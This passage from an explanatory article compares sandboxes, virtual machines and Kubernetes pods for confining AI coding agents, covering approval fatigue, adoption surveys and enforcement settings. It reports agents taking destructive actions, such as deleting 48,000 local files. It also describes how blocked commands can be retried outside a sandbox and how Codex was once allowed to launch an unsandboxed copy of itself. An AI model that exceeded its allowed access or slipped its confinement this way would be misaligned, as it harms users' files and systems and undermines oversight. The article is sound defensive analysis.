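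The third case differs because the agent deleted local files. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a September allegation that Claude Code deleted that many files from a developer's computer. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which are Windows folders that lead to other folders. A virtual machine would probably have limited the loss to the folders its owner had shared. Docker Sandboxes, for instance, do not follow symbolic links, a similar kind of redirection, out of the shared folder. In a pod with its own copy of the project, the agent could have deleted only that copy. A laptop sandbox that blocked writes outside the project might also have limited the loss.

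These three cases come from press reports, and the most dramatic accidents get the most attention. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data-security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker, but the count does not give a rate because nobody knows how many agent sessions ended without trouble. The three cases still suggest that a virtual machine or pod can protect files on the computer where the agent would otherwise have run, but cannot protect a remote system if the agent has a powerful login to it.

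### One bug fix on three hosts

Suppose a shop's website sometimes charges the wrong tax, and Alice asks Claude Code to fix the bug and run the tests. The tests download packages from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript. They also need a PostgreSQL database, and the `.env` file in the project folder contains the key to one that Alice's whole team shares.

On Alice's Mac, with Claude Code's shell sandbox off, the agent edits the project directly and the tests run immediately. Each package's install script runs under her user account. The script can read the database key, her SSH keys and her other projects, and it can connect to the office network.

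In a Docker sandbox with default settings, the agent can access only the project folder. That folder contains `.env`, so the agent can read the database key. Docker's network rules initially block the connection to the team's shared database, so the tests fail. If Alice permits the connection, the agent can do anything to the database that the key allows.

In an ordinary pod, the agent works on a copy of the project, and the pod doesn't contain Alice's personal files. Her company supplies the database key, a GitHub token and a key for the model as environment variables. By default, Kubernetes also adds a token for the cluster's control interface. Without a network policy, generated code can contact the internet and every other pod.

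On all three hosts, the most useful improvement is to replace the shared database with a disposable one of invented data. Its password opens nothing else, so a leak does no harm, and Alice can recreate it if the agent deletes everything. Claude Code's cloud sessions come with PostgreSQL for this purpose, though the agent has to start it. In a Docker sandbox, the agent can run the database in a container inside the virtual machine.

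When a bug appears only with real data, the company could make a copy of the data without customers' personal details, or create a temporary account with read-only access to a few tables. Either option takes more work than copying the existing key, which is probably why people copy it.

The remaining controls differ by host:

- On the Mac, Alice moves the team's key out of the project and runs the whole of Claude Code in Anthropic's sandbox runtime. She makes her private folders unreadable and lets the agent write only to the project, a temporary folder and the settings files that Claude Code needs. She permits npm, Anthropic's addresses and the one local socket on which the test database listens. The agent gets an ordinary database account, because an administrator's account could give it access to more of the Mac.
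- In the Docker sandbox, she chooses clone mode and moves `.env` out of the project, because clone mode would still let the agent read it. She shortens the allowlist and turns off both SSH agent forwarding and the skills store.
- In the cluster, the platform team runs the generated code in a separate pod under gVisor, with no cluster token. The test database runs in a second container in that pod, which is acceptable because it holds nothing worth stealing. Packages come from an internal server. The agent runtime stays in another pod and reaches the model and GitHub through a gateway that holds the keys.

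The table compares what the agent can reach before and after these changes. In the last row of each pair, the pod entries describe the pod that runs generated code.

| Reach | Controls | Laptop | Virtual machine | Pod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Before | Everything Alice can open | The project, writable, with `.env` | A copy of the project |
| | After | The project, plus the tools and settings it needs | A private clone, and the original project read-only | A copy of the project |
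| Credentials | Before | The team's database key and all of Alice's stored keys | The team's database key, and use of her SSH keys | The team's database key, and tokens for GitHub, the model and the cluster |
| | After | The Claude login and a test password | A test password | A test password |
| Network | Before | The internet and the office network | Docker's default list and the team's database | The internet and every other pod |
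| | After | npm and Anthropic | npm, Anthropic and a source for the database image | The internal package server |
| Processes and devices | Before | Alice's programs, local services and permitted devices | The virtual machine's own programs, and writing to the laptop's clipboard | The pod's own programs |
| | After | Mainly its own programs and the test database | The virtual machine's own programs, and the clipboard if Alice leaves it on | The pod's own programs |
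| What remains afterwards | Before | Any file the agent changed on the laptop | The project's files, and the virtual machine until Alice deletes it | Changes the agent pushed, and any permanent storage |
| | After | The project's files and some Claude Code settings | Commits that Alice fetches, and the virtual machine until she deletes it | Changes that the runtime pushed |

Before the extra controls are added, no host is best in every row. The pod keeps the agent away from Alice's personal files but gives it the widest access to other servers. The virtual machine starts with the shortest list of network destinations. The laptop exposes the most overall, because the agent starts with all of Alice's access.

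After the changes, the agent has much the same access on every host. It can alter the project, download packages and use a disposable test database. The main remaining differences are the kernel, the Claude login inside the laptop's sandbox, and the lack of a direct route from the pod's generated code to the model. For this task, the controls affect the agent's access more than the choice of host does, which supports the engineers who put inputs first.

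The choice of host still matters when someone forgets a control. On the laptop, the agent can read any folder Alice forgets to hide. In a virtual machine, it can read only what she shares, and if she forgets something the tests fail and she notices. Files also have to be shared explicitly with a pod, but its network access is open unless someone remembers to block it or the platform team has set a default that does.

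## Whether people keep the isolation switched on

Alice can also skip the boundary. She can start the agent directly on her laptop instead of in a virtual machine, turn off Codex's sandbox, or never turn on Claude Code's. Supporters of laptop sandboxes argue that whether people use the boundary matters more than how strong it is, and that people will keep using one they barely notice.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a laptop sandbox stops 80% of harmful actions when it is on, and people have it on in 90% of sessions. Suppose also that a virtual machine stops 99% when it is used, but people use it in only 40% of sessions. If harm is equally likely in every session, the sandbox stops 72% of all harmful actions and the virtual machine about 40%.

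Supporters of virtual machines can reply that harm isn't equally likely in every session. If developers use the virtual machine for unfamiliar code and unattended work, the 40% of sessions that run in it might contain 80% of the harmful actions. The virtual machine would then stop about 79% of all harmful actions, slightly more than the sandbox. A weak sandbox may also lead Alice to leave an agent alone when she would otherwise have watched it.

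Nobody has published real values for these percentages. There is better evidence on what people do when a tool keeps interrupting them.

### Approval fatigue

Developers who want some control over an agent without isolating it have mostly relied on permission prompts. Anthropic reported in its August 2026 announcement about auto mode that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the approved commands are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

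Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed each tester a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Alice would. The result also suited Anthropic, which was announcing that a classifier would replace the prompts. But the low stakes don't easily explain why refusals became rarer as sessions went on.

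Smaller studies had similar results. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the user's files, so even a careful reader would have had little basis for a decision.

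Many people avoid the prompts by approving commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover any command that starts with an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts turned off. Some of those sessions may run inside a container or virtual machine, as Anthropic recommends, but the announcement doesn't give the number.

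Approval fatigue is a good argument for isolation, because a boundary limits the hundredth command as strictly as the first. The argument applies to virtual machines and pods as much as to laptop sandboxes, provided people use them.

### A survey of sandbox use

Before building SideKernel, Prasakis ran an online survey to find out what stops people from using sandboxes. The 80 respondents came from Prasakis's professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich, and course forums and chat channels at Georgia Tech. Of these, 68 used AI coding agents:

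- 26 (38.2%) were using a sandbox
- 7 (10.3%) had stopped using one
- 35 (51.5%) had never used one

Those who had never used a sandbox could give more than one reason. Twenty-one had never considered using one, 11 didn't know of any good options, and 9 thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Seven considered their agent's built-in sandbox sufficient, and 4 had looked into using a sandbox but found it too difficult.

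Prasakis calls the survey an "informal signal" and does not claim the results apply to developers in general. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity, so Prasakis expects real adoption to be much lower than 38.2%.

The survey may also have undercounted people whose agents were sandboxed. The seven who relied on a built-in sandbox appear among those who had never used a sandbox. Counting them as users would raise the share from 38% to 49%. That figure could be too high, because Claude Code was the most common agent in the survey and its sandbox is off by default. People often don't know which limits apply to their agent, so finding the true share would require checking their settings.

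The answers give some support to both sides. A sandbox that is on by default would reach the 21 people who had never thought about sandboxes, while making virtual machines easier to use would not. Codex already has a default sandbox, and the code editor Zed now sandboxes its agent's terminal by default too. But the people who had chosen a sandbox often chose a strong one. Of the 26 current users, 12 used Docker Sandboxes and 9 used a full virtual machine, while 7 used Nono, a tool that relies on the host's kernel. Some used more than one.

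### The obstacles, and a comparison of features

Prasakis asked the 33 current and former users what they found difficult. Eight said they had to set up their tools, settings and logins from scratch, and eight had trouble with ports and networking. Seven found sharing files with the host hard or slow. Only four complained that the sandbox was slow or slowed down their machine, so for this group easier setup would probably help more than a faster hypervisor.

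Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. Six of the seven people who had stopped said that the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. That group is tiny, but its answers suggest that people may give up a sandbox even after doing the work of installing it.

Prasakis then wrote 23 tests based on the three main obstacles and ran the tests on five microVM products for Macs. A product passed a test if it had a documented, built-in way to do the task, however awkward.

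| Tests | Docker Sandboxes | SideKernel | Microsandbox | Shuru | SmolVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File sharing (9) | 6 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Networking (5) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Setup (9) | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total (23) | 19 | 19 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Prasakis built SideKernel, chose and scored the tests, and used the same survey to decide which features SideKernel should have, so its high score is unsurprising. Fixed pass criteria make the scoring easier to check, but they don't remove the bias in the choice of tests.

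The tests also measure features rather than security. SideKernel gets credit for automatically making new network ports available on the Mac, which Prasakis accepts as a security risk. Docker Sandboxes gets credit for letting users permit individual websites. This helps security, but the test doesn't measure how well the restriction withstands an attack. Because all five products use microVMs, the comparison can't show whether people would find Seatbelt or bubblewrap easier to work with.

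### How many interruptions a sandbox removes

Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Prompts fall because, in the sandbox's "auto-allow" mode, most commands inside the boundary run without asking the user. A user who turns on the sandbox but keeps regular permissions still gets the usual prompts.

Anthropic didn't publish the number of users, the period or the kinds of task the figure covers. Its staff also know the product unusually well. The figure counts prompts, so it doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox stopped, how many people kept it on, or whether it protects better than a virtual machine. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that approving commands automatically inside a sandbox limits the risk only if the sandbox is configured correctly. If Alice has made the wrong folder writable,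 she may no longer see a prompt that would have alerted her.

Other companies have published similar figures, but they count different things. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than its unsandboxed ones. They also report that a third of requests on supported platforms run in the sandbox, a rare figure for actual use. On Macs, they had chosen a lighter sandbox over virtual machines because of the machines' start-up time and memory use. Most requests still ran without the sandbox, so convenience alone doesn't guarantee use.

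An agent in a sandbox can still interrupt its user often. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280, and the other 720 would have needed a person's approval. That is about one interruption for every 14 actions, or more than 20 in a session of 300 actions.

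Trębacz and colleagues warn that this friction leads some users to switch to "Full Access", which removes the sandbox, and others to write very broad exceptions. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox. One had given Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself without a sandbox or approval prompts.

OpenAI responded by having a second agent review requests to leave the sandbox. In the sample, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests, and only 3 of the 7 rejections led Codex to stop and ask the user. The sandbox stayed on for the other 9,280 actions, which is an advantage over Full Access.

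Claude Code's auto mode works without a sandbox, so Alice can now avoid most prompts while leaving the sandbox off. The sandbox's 84% reduction in prompts therefore gives her less reason to turn it on than it once did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because users have to configure each new capability. Auto mode's classifier takes less work, but it can misjudge a command and isn't a security boundary.

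### When the isolation fails to start or blocks a command

A sandbox can be switched on in the settings without confining anything. On some versions of Ubuntu, a system restriction prevents bubblewrap, which Claude Code uses for its sandbox, from working. By default, Claude Code then shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, subject to its usual permission checks. Until a recent version, it didn't check for the Ubuntu restriction at startup, so its sandbox panel didn't show the problem.

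Even a working sandbox will block some legitimate commands. Suppose Alice's tests connect to a database through a driver that can't use Claude Code's network proxy. The tests fail, and Claude Code may ask to run them again outside the sandbox. The outcome depends on Alice's settings, as Anthropic documents:

| Situation | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox can't start | Default | Commands run without it |
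| | `failIfUnavailable` on | Claude Code refuses to start |
| The sandbox blocks a command | Manual approval | Alice sees a prompt marked "unsandboxed" |
| | Auto mode | A classifier decides |
| | `bypassPermissions` | The command runs outside without a prompt |
| | `dontAsk` | Claude Code refuses to run it outside |
| | `allowUnsandboxedCommands` off | Claude Code can't retry it outside |

If Alice approves, the tests run with her full access to the laptop. If she gets tired of approving them and writes a rule that always allows the test command, the rule also covers retries outside the sandbox. With manual approval, she will see no further prompts for those tests. The sandbox is still on, but it no longer confines the test program, which runs the most unfamiliar code.

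She can also list commands that should always run outside the sandbox. Anthropic recommends granting access to one more folder or website instead, if that is enough, because the other limits then stay in place. If she wants to allow retries, she can add a rule that makes Claude Code ask before each one, even in auto mode or with other prompts turned off.

Like Claude Code, Codex asks before a command leaves its sandbox, but turning off prompts has a different effect in each product. OpenAI says that with the approval policy set to `never`, Codex does what it can within its sandbox. Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` retries a blocked command outside the sandbox without asking, unless the user has disabled retries or added a rule that requires a prompt. Someone who moves from one product to the other could easily confuse the two settings. Codex users who want only some prompts can choose a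 "granular" policy, which automatically rejects selected kinds of request.

On Linux, Codex warns the user at startup if bubblewrap is missing or its replacement can't set up the private view of the disk. When the sandbox can't run inside a container, OpenAI advises switching it off. The container is then still a boundary, but Alice would have none if she switched the sandbox off while running Codex directly on her laptop.

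Agents also need error messages that explain why a command failed. Betts and colleagues found that Cursor's agent would repeat a blocked command unchanged. They changed the error messages to include which sandbox limit had blocked the command and, sometimes, a suggestion to request more access. The agent then recovered much better from failures. This change probably makes people more willing to keep the sandbox on, but it also encourages the agent to request exceptions.

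An agent that runs entirely inside a virtual machine usually has no built-in way to retry a blocked command on the laptop. A pod that requests gVisor won't start on a node that lacks it. Neither setup silently falls back to weaker isolation, but Alice can still lose patience, close the virtual machine and start the agent directly on her laptop.

### What an organization can enforce

A company can take some of these choices away from Alice. How much it can control depends on where the agent runs.

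| Where the agent runs | How the company can require isolation | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop sandbox | Managed settings for the agent | Use of a different agent, and some exceptions the developer adds |
| Container or virtual machine | An approved image, plus device management that blocks the agent elsewhere | Use of agents the device management doesn't recognize |
| Kubernetes cluster | Admission rules that reject pods without the required isolation | Use of an agent outside the cluster |

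A company can send managed settings to every developer's machine. These override the developer's own settings, except in a few cases where a stricter personal setting still applies. The company can use them to turn on Claude Code's sandbox, make Claude Code refuse to start without it, and keep it from retrying commands outside the sandbox. In current versions, this also stops a project's own files from loosening the sandbox.

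Alice can still use her personal settings to list commands that run outside the sandbox or to make more folders writable, because Anthropic gives administrators no way to lock either setting. Commands she types herself also usually run outside the sandbox. The sandbox doesn't support Windows directly, so if a company requires it there, Claude Code won't start unless developers use WSL2 or a container.

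*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a policy that keeps the company's own employees in a sandbox by permitting only Codex's read-only and workspace-write modes, so they can't choose full access. OpenAI delivers the policy through its cloud service, Apple's management system and files on each machine. Business and enterprise customers can also use the cloud service to send requirements to Codex's desktop app, command-line tool and editor extension.

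Even under this policy, OpenAI lets some common commands run outside the sandbox without approval, such as those that view pull requests or read logs from a Kubernetes cluster. It also records how often the network limits block a command or prompt the user, and uses this to find settings that need adjusting. Other companies would benefit from doing the same, because developers have a reason to look for another tool if a limit keeps blocking their ordinary work.

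Claude Code can't by itself force developers to run it in a container or virtual machine. A team can put a dev container's definition in its repository, but Anthropic calls this a convention because developers can still run Claude Code outside the container. An organization that wants to prevent this has to distribute Claude Code in an approved image and use device management or a list of permitted software to stop people from installing it elsewhere. This takes more administration than a settings file, but it puts the whole agent inside the container or virtual machine.

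Cluster rules are the hardest for a developer to avoid. The API server can reject a pod that breaks them, whichever company made the agent, and Alice can't add an exception unless she has permission to change the rules. But the rules don't apply to an agent she runs on her laptop with her own cluster login, so a company that wants its agents to run only in the cluster has to manage its laptops too.
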